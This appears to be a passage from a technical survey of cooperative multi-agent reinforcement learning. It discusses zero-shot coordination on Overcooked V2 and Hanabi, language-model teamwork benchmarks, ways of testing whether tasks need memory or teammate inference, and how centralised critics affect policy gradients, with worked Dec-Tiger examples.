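Overcooked V2 was an open problem until late 2026. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write a policy as a computer program instead of training a neural network. Each model had two hours to write a program that would work well with an unknown partner, testing it with a copy of itself and revising it. Every run started afresh with a differently worded prompt.

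On all six layouts, programs from each of the four main models worked better with unfamiliar partners than any earlier method did. The best model on each layout scored between 137 and 218, while the best earlier method scored between 6 and 112. The programs also worked with programs from other companies' models. On Yokai with imperfect memory, the best programs averaged 6.9 with separately written partners, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Some of the programs explicitly model how their partner will respond, detect when it departs from a convention, and adopt a new one.

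The models may have read about these benchmarks, so Chirra and colleagues checked how much they knew. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods. The programs also remained compatible on two new layouts, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. Shared background knowledge could still explain the results, since models that have read much the same text may find the same signals natural. People also rely on shared background when they cooperate with strangers.

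Hanabi is a more demanding test because the researchers could pair their agents with bots that play like people. One type of bot learned from over 147,000 human games. Another, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows written conventions popular among human players. All scores in the table are for two-player games.

| Agent | Own partner | Another run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
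|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained to imitate a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

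The second row uses a method from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), which strongly rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training. The paper proves that with a large enough reward for randomness, an idealised version of the learning algorithm always reaches the same joint policy, wherever it starts. In Hanabi, agents from separate runs were almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did worse than ordinary IPPO when paired with the bots trained on human games. So agents that agree on how to read a hint can still misread a person's hint. Off-belief learning, which has agents interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, did well with the bots trained on human games but failed with the one that followed written conventions.

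The last row combines the two approaches. A recurrent network learned through self-play, with an added incentive to copy the program's moves. Paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, it scored higher than the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself.

### Language-model agents with private facts

In 2026, researchers also built benchmarks in which language models exchange messages as they play, without having trained together. An agent can ask a teammate directly for what it needs, so inferring what teammates know matters most when messages are scarce or the agent doesn't know whom to ask.

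*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes three types of task. In one, two agents each hold half of the evidence for a question. In another, five agents with private calendars must find a 20-minute slot when all are free. In the third, four to eight agents with limited views collect resources on a grid and send messages to one teammate at a time. The model Qwen-Plus scored highest on all three, with 59.24 out of 100 on the questions, 63.5 on the calendars and 62.05 on the grid game.

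These scores depend heavily on the help the agents get. In the calendar task, Qwen-Plus scored 13.5 with free conversation, 40 with a structured memory of who was available and which slots the group had rejected, and 63.5 when the researchers also imposed a fixed procedure of proposing and voting. That procedure gives the agents a convention they would otherwise have to find themselves. In the grid game, memory alone raised the score from 38.73 to 53.39 without any communication, and messages added less than 9 points, so most of the measured improvement came from remembering the map. Chu and colleagues tested mainly cheaper and older models, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

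*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in a simulated household. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows some private facts, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. In half of the tasks, agents also have private side goals, so the reward is not purely shared. A coding agent wrote the tasks, and the researchers rejected any that agents failed even when given all the private facts. A team that fails one of the remaining tasks therefore probably has trouble sharing or using information, rather than moving objects.

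After each episode, the researchers also asked the agents what their teammates knew. On the harder half of the benchmark, the seven models answered 45% of these questions correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. In one failure, only one agent knew which table to use. It messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the teammate it could reach.

The zero is less striking than it looks, because the coding agent wrote the hard tasks from examples, 90% of which current models had failed, and a model had to succeed three times in a row when a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time. On the standard half, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so the gap between knowing and acting was reversed. The models tested are also older than the ones that solved Overcooked V2.

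Training can improve such agents. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict a summary of its partner's private reasoning before choosing its own move. Its Hanabi score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25, and its average score on three layouts of the original Overcooked rose from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent that could read its partner's actual plans averaged 117.7 on those layouts. Since both cooks see the whole kitchen, that agent's advantage over the untrained model came from knowing its partner's intentions, and the trained model gained about half as much.

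## How can one tell whether a benchmark needs memory or teammate inference?

For three-step games of Dec-Tiger and Box Pushing, one can work out by arithmetic how much memory and teammate inference improve the score. For larger tasks, researchers have to train agents and see how the score changes when they remove the agents' observations or memory, or replace some of the teammates. They can also leave the team unchanged and measure how closely its actions depend on what it has seen. The table lists these tests in order of how much a clear result proves.

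| Test | What a clear result proves | What a result can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Take away observations | If blind agents score near the optimum, a convention is enough | If they score badly, the task may need observations, or training may have missed a good script |
| Take away memory | If reactive agents score near the optimum, the task doesn't need memory | If recurrent agents do better, they may remember the environment, their teammates or only the time |
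| Replace teammates | If the score holds up with strangers, the team doesn't depend on a private agreement | If it drops, the cause may be a clash of conventions or just unfamiliar situations |
| Measure information in the trained policy | Very little without the other tests | A positive estimate may come from useful inference, a useless habit or estimation error |

Removing memory or teammate inference from the agents is most informative when they still succeed, because a single successful policy proves that the task can be solved without the removed ability. If they fail, the training run may be at fault.

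The condition "near the optimum" is also necessary. In three-step Dec-Tiger, the best reactive team and the best open-loop team both score −6. A team that remembers the sounds can score 11.19 points higher, so comparing only the first two teams would wrongly suggest that the sounds are worthless.

### The Prediction Game

The Prediction Game from the first section rewards four agents for guessing one another's actions. It combines several of these tests. Tessera and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on it with IPPO, then replaced two members of each trained team with agents that followed fixed rules. Sighted agents saw their two neighbours' previous actions.

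| Agents | Original team | Two members replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sight and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sight only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

An agent with neither sight nor memory has the same action probabilities at every step. Its teammates can predict its actions only if it picks one action nearly every time, so these agents must have settled on almost constant actions to score 9.23. Sight and memory together added less than one point.

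After the replacement, the scores of all four kinds of agent were within each other's margins of error. The sighted agents could see what their new neighbours were doing, but they had never needed that information. The drop in their scores is weaker evidence of a convention than the blind agents' 9.23, since unfamiliar partners can also lower the score of an agent that does infer what its teammates are doing.

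The experiment with cycling partners shows what memory adds. One partner might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and another 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1, with a new random starting point in each episode. A reactive agent does best to guess that the partner will repeat its last action, which is right two-thirds of the time with the first partner and half the time with the second. An agent with memory can track when the partner is due to change and be right nearly every time. This fits the result that recurrent agents learned to predict these partners and reactive agents did worse.

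Still, tracking such a partner takes modest skill, because its actions depend only on the clock and a random start. The learner has to count but doesn't have to work out what the partner has seen.

Tessera and colleagues also tested blind agents on MaBrax, where different agents control different joints of a simulated robot. On several robots, agents with no input, not even the time step, earned a non-trivial share of the reward. Part of the MaBrax score is therefore a poor measure of cooperation under partial observability, though the rest may depend on observations.

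### Taking memory away

Researchers usually test for memory by training recurrent and reactive teams under the same conditions and comparing their scores. But a recurrent network also has more parameters and learns differently. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) calls the effect of these other differences memory bias. To measure it, researchers add a memory to an agent that already sees the full state and so has nothing to remember, and record how the score changes. Roughly speaking,

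gap between recurrent and reactive agents = value of remembering + memory bias.

The bias can be large in either direction. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained single agents to control simulated robots while hiding some of the readings. On two of the robots, recurrent agents that saw only positions beat memoryless agents that saw everything. The memoryless agents already had all the information, so the recurrent agents can't have won by recovering what was hidden.

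Tao and colleagues recommend varying the information agents receive while keeping the algorithm and network as similar as possible. They call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state score higher. In their version of the game Battleship, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit. Another also sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would give it, and a third sees the ships. An agent that learns to remember could match the second agent, but usually not the third.

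The same series of comparisons works for a team, with one more comparison to measure the value of knowing what teammates have observed. In three-step Dec-Tiger, that knowledge raises the best expected return from 5.19 to 13.02, a gap that no amount of memory can close. To measure this gap on a larger task, researchers would have to retrain the agents with access to their teammates' observations during play.

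A recurrent agent can also keep track of time by counting steps, while a reactive agent doesn't know the time step unless its observation includes it. A recurrent team may therefore beat a reactive one only because it is better at following a fixed sequence of actions.

### Measuring information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an observation O and an action A,

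I(O; A) = H(A) − H(A | O),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action in bits, and H(A | O) is what remains once the observation is known. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose an agent sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green.

- If it goes left on red and right on green, then I = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- If it ignores the light and flips a coin, then I = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

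An agent that always goes left also gets 0, since its action is never uncertain. In the Prediction Game, an agent makes four choices per step, each among four options, so the maximum is 8 bits. For the teams of four learners, Tessera and colleagues estimated values far below 8, as expected if the agents had settled on nearly constant actions. The estimates were much higher with the cycling partners.

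Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. In their 2026 audit of popular benchmarks, Tessera and colleagues built four measures from it. Below, Aᵢ is agent i's current action, Oᵢ its latest observation, and τᵢ its earlier observations and actions. Agent j is a teammate.

- **History–action relevance:** I(τᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ). How much an agent's past reveals about its action beyond what its latest observation reveals.
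- **Private information flow:** I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ). How much agent i's whole history reveals about agent j's action beyond what j's own history reveals.
- **Action coupling:** I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ). How much two simultaneous actions reveal about each other once both latest observations are known.
- **Directed action information:** the average over all steps of I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ). How much agent i's past reveals about what j does next, beyond j's own past.

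They scale each measure from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the uncertainty that the extra information could have removed. For τ, they use the network's memory in recurrent agents and a window of recent steps in reactive ones.

Dec-Tiger is small enough for exact calculation. In the best three-step plan, each agent listens twice, then opens a door if the two sounds agree and listens again if they don't.

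| Measure | Value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| History–action relevance | 1 | The latest sound leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty about the action, and the earlier sound removes all of it |
| Private information flow | 0 | The agent's own sounds already settle its action |
| Action coupling | 0.07 | Both agents' earlier sounds depend on the same tiger |
| Directed action information | 0.09 | The teammate's earlier sound is a clue to the tiger, and so to what the agent will hear next |

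While both agents listen, neither can observe or affect the other, yet action coupling and directed action information are above zero because both measures pick up a shared cause. Private information flow is zero, even though the agents lose 7.82 points because they can't hear each other's sounds.

### The 2026 audit

Tessera and colleagues applied these measures to 37 scenarios. For each one, they tuned the training settings and trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with recurrent and reactive policies, using 10 random seeds per combination. They left MAPPO out of the original Overcooked, where agents already see everything and a centralised critic adds nothing. Every agent had its own network.

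Memory counted as helpful in a scenario if the recurrent team did statistically significantly better than the reactive team with the same seed and algorithm, and if history–action relevance was above its baseline. The significance test was the one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the paired teams by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. If memory never helped, about two of the 37 scenarios would pass this test by chance.

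The baseline is needed because estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even when two variables are unrelated. It comes from shuffling the order of every agent's actions in each episode, which breaks any link between actions and events, and recalculating the measure. A property counted as present if the real estimate was higher than the average shuffled one for any agent under any of the training set-ups.

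| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random fights | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
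| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History–action relevance was above its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved the score in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that policies often track past information that gives them no advantage, and that agents can usually succeed on these benchmarks without the reasoning that Dec-POMDPs are supposed to require. The particle tasks were the only group in which every scenario met all four criteria.

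In the particle tasks, the measures also vary with the flow of information. Directed action information was highest in Speaker-Listener, at over 0.15, where the listener depends on the speaker's messages. History–action relevance was only about 0.06 in Simple Reference, where the partner can repeat the goal in every message. History–action relevance was highest in Simple Spread, where agents have to avoid each other's landmarks without messages.

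In a separate check, Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations of reactive IPPO agents. Scores fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, as expected, because Simple Spread had the stronger estimated link between observations and actions. This is some evidence that the estimate reflects how much agents rely on their current observations, though it comes from only two tasks.

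### What the estimates pick up

Private information flow is a flawed measure of teammate inference because its true value is zero in every task, not just in Dec-Tiger. Under decentralised execution, an agent chooses its action from its own history and its own random draw, so once that history is known exactly, a teammate's history adds no information about the action. Even in Speaker-Listener, the listener can respond only to messages it has received, which are part of its own history. The 26 positive results must therefore come from imperfect estimation.

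The reactive policies can be used to check the estimates, because a reactive agent's action depends only on its latest observation, so its true history–action relevance is zero. But in the five original Overcooked layouts, Tessera and colleagues estimated it at between 0.10 and 0.17 for reactive agents, and in four of them the estimate was higher for reactive agents than for recurrent ones.

| Overcooked layout | Reactive agents | Recurrent agents |
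|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Cramped Room | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.15 | 0.12 |

This is probably because the estimator compares each moment with similar moments in the data, and no two are exactly alike. Suppose a reactive agent turns left whenever its position is below 4.37. If the estimator groups all positions between 4 and 5, the previous position helps predict which side of 4.37 the agent is on. The history then seems to influence the action, although the agent has no memory.

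A teammate's record can substitute for an agent's own observations in the same way. On Ant, a four-legged MaBrax robot, the estimated private information flow was 0.50 for reactive IPPO agents and 0.01 for recurrent ones. The legs belong to one body, so one leg's recent readings are very informative about another's.

Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this error, because it breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation. Without that link, the history or a teammate's record can't help predict the action by acting as a proxy for the observation. A better baseline for private information flow would redraw each agent's action from its own policy, given its own history, which would preserve the link and so reproduce the error.

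The threshold is also easy to pass. With no real effect, an estimate is above the average shuffled value about half the time, so if four training set-ups each get an independent chance, at least one passes 94% of the time. Tessera and colleagues describe the rule as conservative, which is true when it finds a property absent, but it is lenient about finding one present. In the original Overcooked, action coupling counted as present in all five layouts with estimates of 0.01 to 0.02.

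Estimates also differ between the group's two studies. For two-player Hanabi with IPPO, the 2025 study estimated the information that observations carry about actions at 69% of the theoretical maximum, while the audit estimated it at 10–11% of the actual uncertainty about the action. The actual uncertainty can't exceed the theoretical maximum, so the same amount of information should have given at least as high a percentage in the audit. The training runs were not identical, but such a large gap suggests that the estimates are rough. Tessera and colleagues warn that the estimators are biased, especially with long histories or many actions, and advise caution with borderline cases.

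The finding that memory helped in 16 scenarios is more reliable because it comes from comparing returns, which doesn't depend on these estimates. The 26 scenarios with private information flow may still differ from the others in some real way, such as how much the agents' observations overlap, but 26 is not a count of tasks that require teammate inference.

### Why memory didn't help in Hanabi

In Hanabi, recurrent teams scored only 0.279 points higher than reactive ones, out of a possible 25, and the difference wasn't significant. This seems odd for a game about remembering hints and working out what they meant.

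In the standard software, players don't need to remember past hints. Bard and colleagues designed the default observation to include everything those hints have revealed about each card, including what they rule out. For example, a card that wasn't part of a hint about red is marked as not red. They write that this "removes the memory task", and they think people find remembering cards a dull distraction. The software also offers a minimal observation without this record, for researchers who want to test memory. Neither study by Tessera and colleagues reports using the minimal observation, and the 2025 study's observations also included the whole discard pile.

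The default observation still omits some information. It records that a card is red, but not whether the hint came when the red stack was empty or three turns later, which could help explain why the teammate gave it. But the observation does include the last action, so a reactive player can respond to a hint at once, and a pair can agree on what each hint means. The result shows that a reactive pair can do about as well as recurrent pairs trained the same way. It doesn't show that memory would be useless with the minimal observation, or that a better learner couldn't gain from memory.

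An older comparison found the opposite, but the agents differed in too many ways to settle the question. Bard and colleagues reported that a recurrent agent scored 22.73 points in the two-player game and a reactive one scored 20.64. The recurrent agent had trained for 20 billion steps and the reactive one for 100 million.

### Why memory helped on every SMAX map

Ellis and colleagues found that teams could win many of the original SMAC maps without observations, but memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps in the audit.

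The size of the effect should be judged against the maximum total reward in SMAX, which is 2. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes the default reward as the scaled damage plus 1 for a win. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SMAX, explains that damage and winning each make up half of the total.

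| SMAX map | Recurrent minus reactive, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| 2s3z | 1.24 |
| 3s5z | 1.17 |
| 8m | 1.13 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0.95 |
| Random fights, 5 units | 0.46 |
| Random fights, 10 units | 0.40 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.34 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.23 |
| 3m | 0.23 |
| Random fights, 20 units | 0.21 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.17 |

The gap is widest on some of the easiest maps. Every win earns 2 points, the maximum return, so a team's average return is at least twice its win rate. On 2s3z, the reactive team scores 1.24 less than its recurrent counterpart, so its return is at most 0.76 and it wins at most 38% of its fights. In the real game, teams without observations won on this map as often as teams with them.

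One explanation is that reactive teams can't follow a script because they don't know the time step. The open-loop teams in SMAC knew it, but Rutherford and colleagues list no clock among a SMAX agent's observations. A recurrent team can count its steps. If this is the reason, memory helps on 2s3z by letting agents follow a convention, the opposite of what a memory test is meant to detect. Training reactive agents that also see the time step would check this.

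The reactive teams may also have failed to learn. Rutherford and colleagues point out that a team with the same units as the enemy can in principle win half its fights by copying the enemy's rules, which use only local information. They treat a lower win rate as a failure to learn. Unless copying those rules takes memory, the reactive teams on 2s3z could have done better. In tuning, Tessera and colleagues tried three learning rates for SMAX, and the highest was best in 45 of 48 cases. The three exceptions were all reactive teams. In 2025 the group had used a rate four times the highest of these, so the best rate may lie outside the range they tried.

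Finally, SMAX units have the sight and attack ranges of the real game instead of SMAC's fixed ones, and the enemy is better at hunting down units that run away. An agent may therefore have more reason to remember an enemy that has moved out of sight. But on 3s_vs_5z, the map where memory was crucial for kiting in SMAC, the gap is only 0.23. SMAX agents can see when a weapon is ready to fire, so they have less to remember.

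The audit also found private information flow on 67% of both the original maps and the SMACv2-style ones. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have made teammates' information more important, as was intended. Apart from the problems with the measure, the samples are small. The figures represent six of nine original maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps, so a different result on one map would have changed the second figure to 33% or 100%. The SMAX versions also reproduce only the random teams and starting positions, which Ellis and colleagues added to defeat scripts. They leave out the extended partial observability challenge, the part of SMACv2 that hides enemies from all but one ally.

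### When memory is needed but doesn't show

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so any gap between recurrent and reactive teams is almost entirely memory bias. Recurrent teams did worse on three of the five layouts, by 36 points on Counter Circuit, 40 on Coordination Ring and 220 on Asymmetric Advantages. On the other two, the typical difference was zero. Gessler and colleagues' cooks scored about 278 on Asymmetric Advantages, so a loss of 220 suggests that some recurrent runs barely learned to cook.

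This makes the zero out of 11 for Overcooked V2 hard to interpret. In its new layouts, only a cook near the sign sees the recipe, so remembering it should be useful once the cook walks away. On the wide version of Demo Cook, recurrent teams scored 11 points below reactive ones. If the recurrent network itself lowered scores by 36 points there, as it did on Counter Circuit, then remembering the recipe raised them by 25 points, and the comparison would not have shown that gain.

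Differences in training can also make memory look more useful than it is. Tao and colleagues found that the number of parallel environment copies can greatly change results, even with the same total number of steps. More copies mean fewer but larger updates. For the particle tasks, the audit's default settings give reactive MAPPO teams 128 copies and recurrent ones 16. Over ten million steps, the reactive teams get about 610 rounds of updates and the recurrent teams about 4,900. This difference may explain some of the recurrent teams' advantage, which was 14.84 points on Speaker-Listener, 6.50 on Simple Reference and 2.50 on Simple Spread.

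Even a clean comparison with enough seeds shows only that a gap exists. In three-step Box Pushing, remembering whether the teammate was in view adds only about 1% to the reward. With enough runs, a significance test would detect that difference, and the task would be classified as needing memory.

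## Why does it matter what the critic can see during training?

IPPO and MAPPO discard their critics after training, but a critic whose estimates are wrong or erratic can leave the agents with worse policies.

Around 2017, researchers began giving critics team-wide information, expecting it to make cooperation easier to learn and training steadier. Lyu and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that nobody had proved this or tested it carefully. Their proofs, which they later extended, contradict much of that expectation. The extra information doesn't help agents find better joint policies, it can make the updates noisier, and in one common form it can move the agents' policies in the wrong direction.

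### Four critics, one formula

Actor-critic methods change each actor along the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the actor's parameters raises the team's expected reward fastest. For agent i it is

E[ Q · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ].

Here πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses action aᵢ after the local history hᵢ, and ∇ log πᵢ is the change to the parameters that makes this action more likely. Q is the reward the team can expect from then on if the agent takes the action, and E averages over training episodes. Because the probabilities of an agent's actions must add up to 1, only the differences between the actions' values affect the gradient. For example, adding 10 to the value of every action after some history doesn't change it.

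The four critics supply different versions of Q. In the table, h stands for the histories of all agents, a for their joint action and s for the state.

| Critic | Gradient for agent i |
|---|---|
| Decentralised | E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) · ∇ log πᵢ ] |
| Joint-history | E[ Q(h, a) · ∇ log πᵢ ] |
| State | E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ ] |
| History-state | E[ Q(h, s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ ] |

The factor ∇ log πᵢ is the same in every row, since the actor has only its own history whichever critic trains it.

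Lyu and colleagues prove their results for fully trained critics, meaning that each critic gives the exact average of the team's future reward under the current policies, given the information it receives. They call this assumption unrealistic, and dropping it changes the comparison considerably, but it separates the effect of the information from the difficulty of learning.

### Who averages over the teammates

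The Morning Game is a one-step task in which two agents make breakfast. Agent 1 picks the food and agent 2 picks the drink.

| | Pickles | Cereal |
|---|---|---|
| Vodka | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 0 | 3 |

If agent 2 picks milk half the time, a decentralised critic values cereal at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A joint-history critic also receives agent 2's choice, so it values cereal at 3 when agent 2 picked milk and at 0 when agent 2 picked vodka. Over many breakfasts, those values also average 1.5.

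The same relation holds in every Dec-POMDP:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

The decentralised value is the joint-history value averaged over what agent i doesn't know about its teammates. Since ∇ log πᵢ depends only on agent i's own history and action, it stays constant during this averaging, so the expected policy gradient is the same with either critic. A decentralised critic does the averaging while it learns the values. With a joint-history critic, the averaging happens later, over many policy updates in which the teammates behave differently.

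So, on average, a joint-history critic can't lead agents to a good joint policy that decentralised critics would miss. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, an older one-step task in which two agents each pick one of three actions.

| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

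If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Agent 2's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Decentralised critics learn these averages, and both agents move towards C.

A joint-history critic soon learns that the pair (A, A) is worth 11. But agent 1's update for A uses that 11 only when agent 2 also picked A, and it uses −30 and 0 just as often, so the average is again −6.3. In 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic ended at (C, C), worth 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always found (A, A).

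Agent 2 would have to pick A about 65% of the time for A to become agent 1's best choice, assuming agent 2 split its other choices evenly. From (C, C), the agents could still improve one at a time, first to 6 when agent 2 switches to B and then to 7 when agent 1 does the same. They would then be stuck, because an agent that tries A alone gets −30. This is a minimal example of the shadowed equilibrium in Move Box. To escape it, both agents would have to explore at the same time, and none of the critics makes them do that.

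### Noisier updates

Two gradients can have the same average but vary by different amounts from one update to the next. In the Morning Game, the decentralised critic gives 1.5 for cereal every time, while the joint-history critic gives 3 or 0. Suppose agent 1 tries each food once. In one case out of four, agent 2 picks vodka both times, so the joint-history critic gives 0 for cereal and 1 for pickles, and the update favours pickles. With the decentralised critic, every such pair of updates favours cereal.

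Lyu and colleagues prove that the joint-history gradient always has equal or higher variance. Up to a constant factor, the difference is

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · |∇ log πᵢ|² ],

which can't be negative. The variance inside the formula measures how much the joint value changes with things agent i doesn't know. One source is the teammates' actions, as with the milk and the vodka. The other is what the teammates have observed, which Lyu and colleagues illustrate with the Guess Game. Each of two agents sees a random bit and names a bit. The team earns 10 if both name the bit that the other saw, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Neither agent has any information about the other's bit, so every policy averages 0, and a decentralised critic gives exactly 0 every time. A joint-history critic gives 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. That is a variance of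 50 in the updates of agents that have nothing to learn.

Both sources tend to grow with the size of the team, since each additional teammate brings its own observations and choices.

This result needs a qualification for methods such as IPPO and MAPPO, which multiply ∇ log πᵢ by an estimate rather than an exact Q. They take the rewards that followed the action, usually with a critic's estimate in place of distant rewards, and subtract a baseline, which is the critic's value for the situation before the action. In an invented example, a delivery worth 100 comes half the time, and a teammate has seen whether it is coming. Agent i doesn't know, and its own choice only adds or subtracts 1. After the better choice, the team receives 101 or 1.

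- With a decentralised baseline of 50, the update uses +51 or −49.
- With a joint-history baseline of 100 or 0, the update uses +1 every time.

The joint-history critic therefore makes the updates much steadier in this example. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns exact averages. Under its assumptions, the decentralised critic also supplies the action's exact value, 51, and subtracting 50 gives +1 every time. A PPO method instead works with the rewards of one episode, which vary with the teammate's luck, and a baseline that accounts for that luck can remove the variation.

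McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, worked out when this happens. They study teams in which some members are strangers with fixed policies, and ask whether the critic should receive the strangers' histories. If both critics use the same estimate of the action's value, the extra histories reduce the variance when

ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q).

σ_V and σ_Q measure how much the baseline and the value of the action vary with the strangers' histories, and ρ is the correlation between them. In the delivery example, both vary by 50 and the correlation is 1, well above the threshold of one half. The condition fails when the teammates' histories change the value of the particular action without changing the value of the situation in the same way.

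### The state critic's mistake on Dec-Tiger

The critics that receive histories all give the right gradient on average. The state critic's gradient may be biased, and Dec-Tiger is small enough that the bias can be calculated.

Lyu and colleagues consider the version that ends when a door opens, without discounting. Both agents listen twice. Each then opens the door that its own two sounds point to, or a random door if they disagree. An agent picks the treasure door with probability 0.7225 + 0.255 / 2 = 0.85, so the last step is worth

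0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175.

The two steps of listening lose 4 points, which makes the true value of listening at the start −16.175.

A state critic receives only the tiger's position. The tiger sits behind the same door for all three steps of an episode, and the agents listen on two of them. Given the state alone, the chance that the agents listen on any particular step is therefore two-thirds. The critic's value x for joint listening has to satisfy

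x = −2 + ⅔ · x + ⅓ · (−12.175),

which gives x = −18.175. This is the value for a team that listens three times on average instead of exactly twice, so it is too low by the 2 points of one extra step.

An error of 2 points is small, but the state critic also gives the same value, −18.175, at all other points in the episode, whatever the agents have heard.

| Both agents listen when | True value | State critic |
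|---|---|---|
| they have heard nothing yet | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| each has heard one sound, and the two agree | −1.00 | −18.175 |
| each has heard one sound, and the two differ | −52.67 | −18.175 |
| each has heard two sounds, and all four agree | 17.93 | −18.175 |

In the last row, the agents depart from their routine by listening a third time, then open the same door. Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for this case, but that is the value of opening the door at once. Listening first loses another 2 points, leaving 17.93.

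Their worked example of a biased gradient also contains an error. In it, an agent opens a door, which ends the episode, so the state critic and the joint-history critic both give only the reward. Their listed probabilities lead to about −0.85 for both critics, not the 4.465 they print for the state critic. The theorem still holds because the bias is in the values for listening.

More generally, a state critic goes wrong when two histories imply the same thing about the state but lead the agents to behave differently. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door before the first sound and after four sounds that split two–two. But the agents are about to listen in the first case and open doors in the second, so a value that depends only on the tiger's position can't be right for both.

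### When the mistake changes the agents' behaviour

Only the differences between action values matter, so a wrong value does harm only if it changes which action looks better. After four agreeing sounds, the state critic's error doesn't change this. Opening the right door is actually 2 points better than listening, and the state critic's estimate of that advantage is 38 points.

The comparison can reverse with a better policy. Suppose each agent listens three times and then acts on the majority of the sounds it has heard. One agent has heard "left" twice, and its teammate is about to listen for the third time. The first agent can open the right-hand door alone now, or listen a third time as planned.

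| Critic | Value of listening | Value of opening alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 7.40 | 5.68 |
| State | −1.95 | 5.68 |
| State and step number | 4.05 | 5.68 |

The agent should wait so that both agents can open the treasure door together. The state critic leads it to open early because the critic's value for listening averages this promising situation with all the others, including those where agents have heard nothing. Adding the step number to the critic's input corrects its value at the start of the episode but doesn't fix this choice, since the input still doesn't include the sounds.

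These figures assume that the critic's estimate replaces all rewards after the next one. PPO methods usually mix estimates that use actual rewards for different numbers of steps, weighted by a setting λ that runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 they use one actual reward and then the critic's estimate, while at λ = 1 they use only actual rewards and the critic serves only as the baseline. A baseline that depends on the state doesn't bias the gradient, because the actor chooses actions based on its history, not directly on the state.

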